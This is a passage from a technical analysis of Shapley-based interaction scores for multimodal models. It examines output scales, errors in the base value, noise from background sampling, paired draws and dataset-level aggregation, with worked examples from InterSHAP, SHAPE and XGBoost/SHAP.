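The output can be the probability of the same class for every data point, for example "malignant". Wenderoth and colleagues instead explain the class with the highest probability, which needs no labels and corresponds to the model's actual decision. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so switching classes only reverses the sign of every part, and a single data point gets the same share. The signs matter when averaging over a dataset. Exclusive-or has an interaction value of 0.5 at every data point if the output is the predicted class's probability. If the output is the probability of "yes", the value is 0.5 at half the points and −0.5 at the other half, which average to 0.

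With three or more classes, a modality's share of the credit can depend on which class is being explained. A modality that only moves probability between two other classes gets no credit for the class being explained.

The analyst should pick the class from the complete input and keep it for every coalition. Taking the highest probability afresh for each masked input is an easy coding mistake. The exclusive-or model always assigns a probability of 1 to one class, so all four coalition values would be 1 and the share would be undefined. Wenderoth and colleagues write only that they use the highest class probability, but their results show that they kept the class fixed. One of their models sorts blood-forming cells into four types, and its base value for cells that it classifies as B-cell progenitors is 0.007, whereas the highest of four class probabilities can never be below 0.25.

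The base values for the other three types are 0.036 for monocyte, 0.444 for neutrophil and 0.513 for erythrocyte progenitors. All four base values add up to 1 because they are the entries of a single average output. The analyst therefore needs to compute that average only once, but must look up the right entry for each data point.

### Probability, log-odds or log-risk

A model can be additive on one scale and not on another. In their glioma study, Swift and colleagues used Cox models, a standard type of survival model. A Cox network outputs a log-risk $h$, and $e^h$ is the patient's risk relative to a reference. They computed the score on $h$ because taking the exponential turns sums into products.

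Suppose the log-risk is $b$ with both modalities masked, and the modalities add $a_1$ and $a_2$ to it. On the log-risk scale, the interaction value is zero. On the risk scale, it is

$$e^{b+a_1+a_2} - e^{b+a_1} - e^{b+a_2} + e^{b} = e^{b}\,(e^{a_1}-1)(e^{a_2}-1)$$

which is zero only if one of the modalities has no effect. If the slide doubles a patient's risk and the genes triple it, the four coalition values on the risk scale are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The main effects are 1 and 2, the interaction value is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the share is 40%. Even two small effects of 0.1 each on the log-risk scale produce a share of 5% after exponentiation. That is as large as anything Swift and colleagues found with mean masking, so on the risk scale they could not have told their models apart from purely additive ones.

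Classifiers have the same problem. Many compute log-odds and then convert them to a probability with the logistic function. If a model's log-odds are 0 with everything masked and each modality adds 3, the probability is 0.5 with both masked, 0.953 with either modality alone and 0.998 with both. Either modality alone brings the probability close to 1, so adding the second raises it only slightly, and the interaction value is −0.41. The share is 31%, close to the 33% of the earlier model in which either of two identical bits is enough for the full answer, so an analyst who looks only at probabilities could easily mistake the model's confidence for redundancy between the modalities.

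SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* shows that converting log-odds to probabilities can reverse the order of feature importance. Its function adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0 and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. At a point where both features are 0, the Shapley values are −0.51 for A and −6.0 for B when the output is in log-odds, and −0.113 and −0.027 when it is a probability. The example does not include interactions, but they can be calculated from the same function. B exceeds 1.5 in 6% of the data and A exceeds 0 in 50.6%, which gives an interaction value of −0.007 on the probability scale. The interaction share is 5% on that scale and 0% on the log-odds scale.

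The documentation recommends log-odds for adding up evidence, and probabilities for people who care about changes in probability. On the probability scale, strong evidence that moves a prediction from 98% to 99.99% counts for less than weak evidence that moves it from 50% to 60%. Log-odds or log-risk seems the better default for testing whether a model combines its modalities, because an additive architecture normally adds on that scale. However, a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so an exact exclusive-or function, which outputs only those two values, can only be scored on probabilities.

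Software defaults can put two models' outputs on different scales without warning. According to SHAP, its tree explainer uses log-odds by default for XGBoost classifiers but probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. With these defaults, differences between two such models' interaction shares would partly reflect the difference in scale. The explainer can also explain the model's loss, and the base value then varies between data points because it depends on each point's label. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities and Swift and colleagues use log-risk, so their percentages would not be comparable even if their formulas were the same.

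### How an error in the base value spreads

Suppose the analyst uses $v(\emptyset) + d$ instead of the correct base value $v(\emptyset)$, while the other three coalition values are right. From the formulas for two modalities,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{each main effect} &\;\text{changes by}\; -d\\
\text{interaction value} &\;\text{changes by}\; +d
\end{aligned}$$

An additive model has a true interaction value of zero, so its measured value is $d$. A base value that is too high makes the model appear to have synergy, and one that is too low makes it appear to have redundancy.

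In the earlier model that only adds up evidence, the coalition values were 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. With a base value of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the main effects fall from 0.25 to 0.15, the interaction value is 0.1, and the share is 25%. With a base value of 0.4, the main effects rise to 0.35, the interaction value is −0.1, and the share is 12.5%. The two errors are the same size but affect the share differently, because a base value that is too high also shrinks these main effects.

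The blood-cell model illustrates how much a wrong base value can matter. In Wenderoth and colleagues' breakdown, the contributions for predicted erythrocyte progenitors are 0.46 from gene activity, 0.02 from proteins and none from interaction. For predicted B-cell progenitors, they are 0.06 from gene activity, 0.01 from proteins and 0.45 from interaction, a share of about 87%. If an analyst assumed that a model with no input should give each of four classes a probability of 0.25, that base value would be too low by 0.263 for the first group and too high by 0.243 for the second. The interaction shares would change from zero and about 87% to 21% and 62%. The error would create an interaction for erythrocyte progenitors, the common cell type, where the model had none, and would shrink the difference between the two groups' shares by more than half.

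### More than two modalities

With $M$ players, the base value occurs in a player's Shapley value only once, in the term for the empty coalition. That term has a weight of $1/M$, so the error changes the Shapley value by $-d/M$. In the interaction index of a pair, the base value also occurs once, with a plus sign and a weight of $1/(M-1)$. The matrix splits this between two cells, so each cell changes by

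$$\Delta\Phi_{ij} = \frac{d}{2(M-1)}$$

and the pair's interaction value, the sum of both cells, changes by $d/(M-1)$. A main effect is the Shapley value minus $M-1$ of these cells, which gives

$$\Delta\Phi_{ii} = -\frac{d}{M} - \frac{d}{2}$$

There are $M(M-1)$ cells off the diagonal, so the interaction total changes by

$$M(M-1)\cdot\frac{d}{2(M-1)} = \frac{Md}{2}$$

The error in each pair gets smaller as modalities are added, while the error in the total grows. The table shows three additive models in which all modalities contribute equally, each with a correct base value of 0.4 and an output of 1. The analyst uses a base value of 0.52 for all three, so $d = 0.12$.

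| Modalities | True main effect of each | Measured main effect of each | Measured interaction value of each pair | Interaction total | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 50% |

The true share is 0% in every row. The six pairs together account for half of the score, though an analyst who inspects them one at a time might dismiss 0.04 as noise. With the Shapley-Taylor index, the interaction total changes by $(M-1)d$, which is worse for three or more modalities.

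### Where the mismatch comes from

A mismatch between the base value and the other coalition values usually arises because the base value looks like a constant that the analyst can take from elsewhere, while the other values come from masking. It can also arise by chance if the analyst estimates the base value from only a few draws.

Using different background sets can cause a mismatch between the base value and the coalition values. In a discussion of GitHub's *Explain Predictions*, a prediction tool, a user noticed that the base value differed slightly from the average probability. Someone replied that SHAP had replaced the reference data with a smaller set of cluster centres to save time. This is harmless as long as every coalition value uses the same centres. Changing only the base value to the average over all the data would create the mismatch.

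Another source of error is using a training average, such as the frequency of a class, as the base value. In the blood-cell data, the frequencies of the four types differ from the model's base values by at most 0.015, so the error would be small. It can be much larger on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average log-odds. If a model gives log-odds of 4 to half the data and −1 to the other half, the base value is 1.5, but the average probability is about 0.63, which has log-odds of 0.51. Using 0.51 as the base value makes $d$ about −1, which is larger in magnitude than the contributions of many modalities.

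The base value may also come from a rule about what an uninformed model would do. The 0.25 in the imaginary blood cell example came from such a rule, and a published score uses another.

### SHAPE and the majority-class rule

In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) proposed a score in which the coalition value, written $V$, is the model's accuracy on a dataset. The score therefore needs labels and describes the dataset as a whole. Their cooperation score for two modalities is the interaction value computed from these accuracies.

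They hide one modality by replacing it with zeros. When both are hidden, they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class instead of running the model. They reason that a model with all-zero input gives the same answer for every data point, and that this answer depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial weights. They also admit that the choice needs more thought.

This rule never gives a lower score than running the model on zeros. All-zero input leads to a constant guess, and no constant guess is more accurate than always guessing the most common class, so $d$ is zero or positive. It is zero when the classes are balanced, as in SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hu and colleagues treat the two sentences as modalities and report cooperation scores of 42.5 for a model that joins the sentences at the start,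 51 to 52 for two models that mix them in every layer, and 10.6 for one that joins them only at the end.

The rule is riskier on unbalanced data. In CMU-MOSEI, a set of spoken opinions with audio and transcripts, 71.04% of the samples are positive. If the model predicted anything other than "positive" on all-zero input, the proper base value would be at most 28.96%, and $d$ would be at least 42 points. This probably did not happen, because the published scores imply that all four models have an accuracy of 71.04% when the text is zeroed, so they seem to predict "positive" whenever they lack the text. Their cooperation scores on this dataset are all within half a point of zero.

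Wenderoth and colleagues reimplemented SHAPE to compare it with InterSHAP, and some of the results looked wrong to them. A neural network scored 16.5 on data where only one modality carried information, and −47.1 on data where both carried the same information. They attributed the discrepancies to the masking and the calculation of base values. Their published results are enough to test this explanation by arithmetic.

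They used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines two rates for a class: how many of the model's guesses for the class are right, and how many of the class's members it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes. On balanced data with two classes, a constant guess and a coin flip both have an accuracy of 50%, but their macro-F1 differs. The constant guess gets 66.7 for the class it always names and 0 for the other, which averages to 33.3, while the coin flip gets 50. A perfect exclusive-or model with one modality missing is right half the time and names both classes. Its score should therefore be

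$$100 - 50 - 50 + 33.3 = 33.3$$

and Wenderoth and colleagues report 33.1. With accuracy, the result would be 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50. The choice of macro-F1 also creates main effects of 16.7 for each modality, so a share computed from these values would be 50%, although neither modality says anything about the answer alone.

We can solve the same formula for the two unknowns, $V(1)$ and $V(2)$. The last column below gives their average, assuming balanced classes and a base value of 33.3.

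| Data and model | Macro-F1 with both modalities | Reported SHAPE score | Implied average macro-F1 with one modality zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modalities needed, exclusive-or function | 100 | 33.1 | 50.1 |
| Both modalities needed, neural network | 92.4 | 27.6 | 49.1 |
| Same information in both, neural network | 97.4 | −47.1 | 88.9 |
| Information in one only, neural network | 99.5 | 16.5 | 58.2 |
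| Random labels, neural network | 50.0 | 15.1 | 34.1 |

The score of −47.1 now looks reasonable. With one modality zeroed, the network still averages 88.9, so either modality alone is nearly enough. If either were fully enough, a score based on accuracy would be 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50. The base value does not cause the negative sign, because raising it to 50, the most that guessing can achieve, still leaves a score of −30.4.

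InterSHAP nevertheless gives a positive interaction value of 0.19 on the same kind of data, and here the masking probably does explain the disagreement. Masking with random draws combines the kept modality with information from another data point, which often contradicts it. Masking with zeros avoids this contradiction, so the network can still predict from the remaining modality.

The 16.5 also suggests a masking error. When the network keeps only the uninformative modality, its macro-F1 should be between 33.3 and 50, since it can only guess. The value with only the informative modality is then at most about 83, compared with 99.5 for the full input, so replacing pure noise with zeros lowered macro-F1 by at least 16 points. InterSHAP, which replaces noise with other noise, measured a share of just 0.2% on these data. A vector of zeros is unlike the noise in the training data, so the drop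 is probably systematic masking error, unless the new implementation of SHAPE is faulty.

For random labels, the implied macro-F1 of 34.1 is close to the value for a constant guess, so the network apparently predicts almost the same class every time one modality is set to zero. Its accuracy would be about 50% in all four coalitions, and an interaction computed from accuracy would be about zero. The reported interaction is 15.1 because it was computed from macro-F1, which penalises a constant guess more than a varied one. Masking therefore explains part of what Wenderoth and colleagues noticed, but on balanced data the majority-class rule causes an error only when combined with a measure that scores constant and random guessing differently.

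### The expected-value offset in SHAP

SHAP calls its base value the "expected value". This number can be wrong even when the attributions are right, as an older example shows. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* explains an XGBoost model of the Adult census data. For each of 2,560 people, the Shapley values plus the expected value should have equalled the model's output in log-odds. The sum was off by 0.5 for 2,557 of them, and by 0.36, 0.58 and 0.84 for the other three.

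Alibi then ran Kernel SHAP, a slower method that works with any model. Kernel SHAP's base value matched the average prediction on the background set, while the tree method's differed from that average by 0.5. The two methods' Shapley values were close, differing by at most 0.15 across 500 people. Alibi traced the offset to `base_score`, XGBoost's starting value for training, which SHAP had added to the expected value.

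The likely reason is a confusion of units. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the library stores the starting value of a logistic model as a probability. SHAP seems to have added the 0.5 as if it were in log-odds, but a probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, so it should have added 0. Alibi suggests setting `base_score` to 0, which by XGBoost's description would be an odd remedy for a logistic model, because a probability of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity.

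The offset does not affect scores that come directly from SHAP's interaction matrix, because the attributions were essentially correct. It does affect an analyst who calculates $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ with separate masking code but takes the base value from SHAP. For example, if two modalities independently add 1 and 0.5 to the log-odds, the main effects come out as 0.5 and 0, and the interaction value comes out as 0.5 instead of 0. The additive model then has an interaction share of 50%.

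XGBoost and SHAP have since changed the relevant code several times. XGBoost has estimated the starting value from the training data since version 2.0, so a similar confusion would now rarely produce an offset of exactly 0.5. With a starting probability of 0.25, for example, the offset would be 0.25 − (−1.10) = 1.35. XGBoost's *3.1.0 (2025 Sep 22)* (2025) introduced a separate starting value for each output of a model with several outputs, and its *3.1.3 Patch Release (Jan 08 2026)* (2026) lists a correction to how SHAP handles these values. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list an improvement to `base_score` in November 2025 and a fix for offsets in multiclass models on graphics cards in May 2026. The recent entries do not mention Alibi's case, and Seldon's *Tree SHAP*, a page in Alibi's newer documentation, still includes the example. Testing the installed versions is therefore safer than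 assuming the problem is gone.

### Two checks and their blind spots

The sum check adds all attributions to the base value and compares the result with the model's output. The two should match for every data point, apart from rounding. A constant gap, like the 0.5 in Alibi's example, suggests a fault in the reported base value, while a varying gap suggests a fault in the attributions. SHAP runs this check automatically for Shapley values of tree models, but only on the model's raw scale, so an analyst who explains probabilities must do it by hand. False alarms are common because the sum is often in log-odds while the model's prediction function returns a probability. They can also occur when the rows are in a different order in the two sets of values.

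This check would have exposed the double counting in Swift and colleagues' formula. But a wrong base value still passes if the analyst uses it everywhere. In the evidence model with a base value of 0.6, the sum is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1, which equals the output.

The additive-model check covers that case. The analyst builds a model that only adds one score per modality and runs it through the same code, with the same mask and output scale. The interaction value must be zero. Swift and colleagues' additive model passed, with an interaction below $10^{-15}$. A mismatched base value would have appeared as an interaction of $d$, and a misplaced exponential would also have produced a nonzero interaction.

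The test model should have a base value well away from zero. Otherwise, code that always inserts zero for the empty coalition will pass and then fail on the real model. The check also assumes that the values replacing masked inputs don't depend on the inputs kept, since conditional masking can give an additive model a genuine nonzero interaction. It cannot detect a wrong multiplier, because the expected interaction is zero whatever the multiplier. An exclusive-or model can detect that error because its share is known to be 100%.

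| Error | Sum check | Additive-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported base value differs from the one behind the attributions | Detects it | Misses it |
| Same wrong base value in every formula | Misses it | Detects it, if the value is also wrong for the test model |
| Risk instead of log-risk as the output | Misses it | Detects it |
| Half of the interaction value left out | Detects it | Misses it |
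| Systematic masking error | Misses it | Misses it |

The problem in the last row is the most serious because both checks pass with any fixed replacement, however unrealistic. Neither check could have shown Swift and colleagues that using zeros as the replacement would quadruple the share of their cross-attention model.

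## Random error from a limited number of replacement draws

A base value can also be wrong by chance. When an analyst masks an input with random draws from the data, each masked coalition value is an average over a limited number of model outputs, so repeating the calculation with another random seed gives slightly different scores. Fixed replacement values avoid this sampling error, as does marginal masking that uses every row of the dataset as a replacement.

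Sampling error can be severe under conditional masking, where few rows match the inputs kept. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*. The model is $10x_2$, its two inputs are independent, and one row in the 100-row dataset is an outlier with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. To mask $x_2$ for that row, the analyst averages over all rows with $x_1 = 5$, but the outlier is the only one. v(1) is therefore estimated as 10 instead of 0, and Zhao and colleagues calculate a Shapley value of about 5 for $x_1$, which the model ignores. The same coalition values give an interaction value of 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 and a share of 33%, although the model has no interaction. With marginal masking, every row in the background set counts as a draw, which makes the error smaller and easier to predict.

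### How averaging shrinks the noise

The estimated interaction value for one data point is the true value plus noise:

$$\hat I = I + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{spread of } \varepsilon = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $I$ is the value that unlimited draws would give, $\varepsilon$ is zero on average, $n$ is the number of draws per coalition, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an estimate from a single draw. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. SHAP's documentation gives the same rule for its expected value but calls the quantity a variance, which would fall faster, with $1/n$. It describes 100 draws as good and 1,000 as very good.

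Averaging signed interaction values over a dataset reduces the random error further. If each of $N$ data points gets fresh draws, their errors are independent, and the average has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{nN}$. Noise of 0.087 in each data point's value becomes 0.0027 in the average over 1,000 points.

Taking absolute values first prevents this. Positive and negative errors then both count as positive, and normal noise with a spread of $s$ around zero has a mean absolute value of

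$$s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

More data points only make the estimate of $0.8s$ more precise. The bias is largest when the true value is zero, and it falls to $0.17s$ when the true value is $s$ and to $0.02s$ when it is $2s$. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) addresses a related problem with the mean absolute Shapley value. The absolute value has a corner at zero, where the usual theory behind confidence intervals does not apply, so the paper's estimator smooths the corner.

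Noise raises the interaction share when the true interaction is near zero, because it inflates the numerator. When nearly all of the effect is interaction, the main effects are near zero, so noise inflates the denominator and lowers the share.

### Adding noise to exclusive-or

The exclusive-or model has exact coalition values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and a share of 100%. Each masked run returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a spread of 0.5, so v(1), v(2) and the base value each have a spread of $0.5/\sqrt n$. A main effect is the difference between two of these, and with independent errors its spread is

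$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{0.707}{\sqrt n}$$

The true main effects are zero, so their mean absolute value is 0.8 times this spread, or $0.564/\sqrt n$. The interaction value stays close to 0.5, and the average per-sample share is roughly

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 2 \times 0.564/\sqrt n}$$

For 100 draws, the formula gives 82%. It divides one average by another, whereas the real score averages the ratios. Correcting for this changes the result by less than a percentage point.

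For the model that ignores modality 2, v(1) is exact, but v(2) and the base value are both noisy estimates of 0.5. The interaction value should be zero, but it equals the difference between the errors in these two estimates.

| Draws per coalition | Average per-sample share, exclusive-or (true share 100%) | Average per-sample share, modality 2 ignored (true share 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 82% | about 9% |
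| 1,000 | about 93% | about 3% |
| 10,000 | about 98% | about 1% |

These figures do not depend on the number of data points. By contrast, a dataset score that averages signed values over 1,000 data points, with 100 fresh draws for each, would be about 99.3% for exclusive-or and 0.4% for the other model. Wenderoth and colleagues found gaps in the same two directions between InterSHAP's per-sample and dataset scores. They averaged over $n$ replacements but do not report the value of $n$.

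Reducing this error by adding more draws takes a lot of computation. Getting the exclusive-or share to 99% would take about 50,000 draws per coalition. Even 10,000 draws for the 575 glioma patients would require 11.5 million model runs, or more than ten days at the speed Swift and colleagues report.

An analyst who does not know the true share can still detect the bias by changing the number of draws. As draws increase, the bias shifts the average share steadily in one direction, rather than up or down at random as ordinary noise would. For exclusive-or, the share rises from 82% with 100 draws to about 90% with 400. If the parts causing the bias are truly zero, quadrupling the draws halves the bias, so the remaining bias should be about equal to the eight-point gain. Adding eight points to 90% gives 98%, which is much closer to the truth than either measurement. This extrapolation is less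 reliable if the small parts are not quite zero, because the bias then falls faster.

### One background set for every data point

Averaging over data points removes noise only if their errors are independent. Analysts often draw one background set and reuse it for every data point, as SHAP's deep-learning explainer does. If that set happens to give a base value that is too high by $d$, the base value is too high by $d$ for every data point, and averaging over more of them does not reduce the error.

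The exception is an error whose sign depends on the predicted class. With two classes and the probability of the predicted class as the output, a background set with too many "yes" rows makes the base value too high for data points predicted "yes" and too low by the same amount for the others. These errors cancel in the dataset average if the predictions are evenly split, but 80% of the error remains if 90% of the predictions are "yes". In that case, for a classifier that is always fully confident, a base value from 100 random rows has a spread of 0.03, which leaves an error of about 0.024 in the average base value, however large the dataset is. If v(1) and v(2) come from other draws, this whole error enters the average interaction value. The errors don't cancel in per-sample shares, because each share is computed before any averaging.

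A small background set is particularly unpredictable when some classes are rare. In the blood-cell data, B-cell progenitors make up 1.4% of the cells. The chance that 100 random draws include none is $0.986^{100}$, or about 24%, and it takes 213 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the background set has none, the model's base value for this class would probably fall from 0.007 to almost zero. This drop is negligible next to the 0.45 that the class gets from interaction, but nearly as large as the 0.01 it gets from proteins.

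### Paired draws

An analyst can use separate draws for each coalition or the same draws for all of them. With the same draws, each background row $b = (b_1, b_2)$ gives a complete interaction value of its own:

$$I_b = f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, b_2) - f(b_1, x_2) + f(b_1, b_2)$$

The estimate is the average of $I_b$ over the rows. *The Explanation Game* (2019) decomposes Shapley values in the same way, as averages over many games with one reference row each.

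If the model ignores modality 2, then $f(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, b_2)$ and $f(b_1, x_2) = f(b_1, b_2)$, so $I_b$ is exactly zero for every row. Even a single paired draw therefore gives the right interaction value, whereas separate draws leave the noise that produced the 9% in the table. Pairing also gives exactly zero for any additive model, which makes the additive-model check exact. With separate draws, correct code would fail that check by a small random amount, which the analyst could not easily distinguish from a small bug.

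Pairing does not help with exclusive-or. For the data point with bits 1 and 0, the four equally likely background pairs give interaction values of 0, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 0.5, the correct value, and their variance is 0.75, the same as with separate draws. The masked outputs for a given row are uncorrelated here, so pairing has no common noise to cancel. The share therefore stays at about 82% for 100 draws. Pairing is most reliable at preventing false interaction in models that have no real interaction.

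A dataset score benefits from both pairing the coalitions within each data point and drawing a fresh background set for each point. Fresh sets need not take much more computation than a shared one. When analysts draw whole rows, $f(b_1, b_2)$ is the model's ordinary output for row $b$, which they can compute once for every row in the dataset and then look up. Using the average of all these outputs as the base value would make the base value more precise but break the pairing, so additive models would again show random interactions.

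### Background size in experiments

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, made an early measurement of this noise. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, then explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions using background sets of 100 to 1,000 rows. They drew 100 different sets of each size. If the variance is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows, it should fall tenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows. For age it fell from 153 to 11, and for heart rate from 27 to 5. Across all variables, the reduction ranged from about 5-fold to 23-fold.

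They also ranked the variables by their total absolute Shapley values over all 13,476 admissions. The exact order kept changing between background sets, even when each set had 1,000 rows, especially among variables of moderate importance. Each ranking used a single background set for every admission, so all admissions shared the errors from that set, and adding more admissions would not have removed them.

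In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether such noise changes what people are told about individual decisions. They used four datasets, two on loans (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), one on diabetes and one of census data on income. They trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to a transformer for tables. To separate two sources of disagreement, they either retrained the model and kept the explainer's seed, or kept the model and changed the seed. Each explanation used a background set of 100 rows. They ran every condition five times and compared all ten pairs of runs for each person.

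With the model fixed, the Shapley values seemed stable by one measure, because the overall distance between two runs almost never exceeded Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for random variation. But the set of the three most important features often changed. For the transformer, it differed between two runs in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on diabetes, 24% on income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons, and for about two thirds of the applicants, it was not the same in all five runs. When several features have similar Shapley values, a small error can change their order.

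Retraining generally caused more disagreement than reseeding on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Reseeding can change both the background rows and the coalitions that the explainer samples, and the study does not fully separate the two effects. However, three of the datasets have at most ten features, and the budget covered every coalition for those, so most of the disagreement probably came from the background rows. Consistent with this, disagreement about the top three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19% when the background grew from 100 to 1,600 rows, and on the diabetes data it vanished once the background included all 313 training rows.

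Neither study scored interactions, and the percentages from Hwang and colleagues cannot be converted into errors in an interaction share. But the share combines more averages of the same kind, so a background of 100 rows should not be assumed adequate for per-sample shares just because it is a common default.

### More players and larger groups

Interactions among larger groups are noisier because they combine more coalition values. If the errors in masked coalition values are independent and equal in size, the interaction of two modalities combines three of them and has 1.7 times the spread of one coalition value. The joint interaction of three modalities, the part that no pair accounts for, combines seven and has 2.6 times the spread.

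Splitting modalities into many players adds a different source of noise, because the analyst can then run only a sample of the coalitions. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, analyse how this noise grows. Their method, ProxySHAP, trains a tree-based model to imitate the coalition values and calculates the imitation's interactions exactly. It can then estimate what the imitation missed and add that as a correction. For a standard estimator, which they use for the correction, they prove that the variance of a Shapley interaction among $k$ of $M$ players is at most of the order

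$$\frac{v_{\max}^2\, M^{\,k-1}}{m} \qquad (k \ge 2)$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest absolute coalition value and $m$ is the number of sampled coalitions. For single players, the factor $M^{k-1}$ becomes $\log M$. With 20 players, moving from pairs to groups of three multiplies this bound by 20, so the analyst would need 20 times as many coalitions to keep it the same. In their tests, the correction helped with pairs in small and medium-sized games but often made larger groups worse. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when $m$ is much larger than $M^{k-1}$.

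For Shapley values, *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) removes the randomness of coalition sampling. Its method groups coalitions into layers by how many features are present or absent and uses only complete layers. With 15 features, the first two layers contain 240 coalitions, so a budget of exactly 240 selects the same ones every time. The results can still be inaccurate because every run also omits the same coalitions.

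A score with two modalities avoids this problem because it uses all four coalitions, but it still has noise from the replacement draws. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which calculates Shapley values almost exactly for certain models, states that its guarantees do not cover the error from using a finite background set. An explainer described as exact can therefore still give a different answer for each background set.

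### Reducing and reporting the noise

Pairing is the first remedy to try, since it takes little computation and prevents false interactions in additive models. After that, more draws always help, and Yuan and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out how many the analyst can feasibly run. If the dataset is small enough, using all of it as the background removes the random choice of rows.

Stratified draws take a set number of rows from each of several groups. One method that Hwang and colleagues tested sorts rows by the model's predicted probability, divides them into five equal groups and draws 20 from each. This would hardly help with the B-cell progenitors. Even if they all fell into one group, they would make up only 7% of it, and 20 draws would still miss them 23% of the time. To include them reliably, the analyst would have to draw from each class separately, then weight the rows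 so that each class counts in proportion to its real frequency. Without the weights, stratification would replace a random error in the base value with a systematic one.

A compressed background is meant to represent the data with fewer rows. Compress Then Explain, which selects rows that together resemble the full dataset, lowered disagreement about the most important feature on Give Me Some Credit from 43% to 32%, but it did slightly worse than random rows on German Credit and diabetes. Cluster centres gave much more stable results, but these were misleading because the centres changed the distribution of replacements. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared explanations from 100 background rows with one that used all the training data. The top three features differed in 89% of comparisons when the rows were cluster centres and in 6% when they were random.

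An analyst can measure the noise without any theory by repeating the calculation with new background sets. For one loan applicant, whom the transformer rated 94% likely to be a bad risk, Hwang and colleagues list the median and range of each feature's value over five runs. The credit amount had a median of 0.042 and a range of 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank varied from first to sixth. For interaction scores, the analyst should average the coalition values across runs before computing any share. Five runs of 100 draws are then as precise as one run of 500, whereas averaging the five shares would keep the full bias of 100 draws.

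Paired draws also provide a confidence interval without extra computation. *The Explanation Game* divides the standard deviation of the single-row results by $\sqrt n$ to get a standard error, and the same method works for interaction values. For exclusive-or with 100 draws, the standard error is 0.087, so a 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 runs from about 0.33 to 0.67. These intervals are more reliable for the signed interaction value than for the share, because the share estimate is biased and its interval is therefore centered on the wrong value. For a dataset score with a shared background, the analyst must resample both the background rows and the data points. Resampling only the data points would miss the error they share and make the interval too narrow.

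*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how to detect convergence and choose the number of samples automatically. The CRAN manual for the R package shapr describes a similar procedure that adds coalitions until the estimated variance is low enough. The shapr procedure does not add background rows, so it does not show whether 100 replacement draws are enough for an analysis with two modalities.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, calculate an interval for each modality's Shapley value on a given input. They train a separate predictor for every combination of modalities and measure how much each one reduces the prediction error on labelled data. The intervals show how much a modality's usefulness varies among similar inputs. The method uses no replacement draws, so a narrow interval does not imply a small sampling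 error in an interaction share.

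## Combining sample values into one dataset score

Even if every coalition value is exact, an analyst has to combine many main effects and interaction values to get one score for a whole dataset. The score depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after averaging, and on whether they divide before or after averaging. Published InterSHAP scores are not all calculated in the same order.

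### Three formulas

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two main effects at a data point and $I$ the interaction value. A bar denotes an average over all data points.

$$\text{signed dataset score} = \frac{|\bar I|}{|\bar I| + |\bar m_1| + |\bar m_2|}$$

$$\text{absolute dataset score} = \frac{\overline{|I|}}{\overline{|I|} + \overline{|m_1|} + \overline{|m_2|}}$$

$$\text{average per-sample share} = \overline{\left(\frac{|I|}{|I| + |m_1| + |m_2|}\right)}$$

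Wenderoth and colleagues use the signed score as global InterSHAP and the average per-sample share as its local counterpart. In MSCR, Chen and colleagues write out the signed formula and use it for all their InterSHAP results. The absolute score follows the common practice of ranking single features by their average absolute Shapley values. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls this practice a heuristic.

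The table applies the formulas to four invented data points. The output is the probability of the predicted class, the base value is 0.5 throughout, and all numbers are exact.

| Data point | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Interaction value | Output | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 20% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 25% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 50% |
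| D | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Average with signs | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.85 | |
| Average of absolute values | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.15 | | |

The signed score is 0.05 / 0.35 = 14%, the absolute score is 0.15 / 0.45 = 33%, and the average per-sample share is 49%. The signed score is lowest because the redundancy at B cancels the synergy at C.

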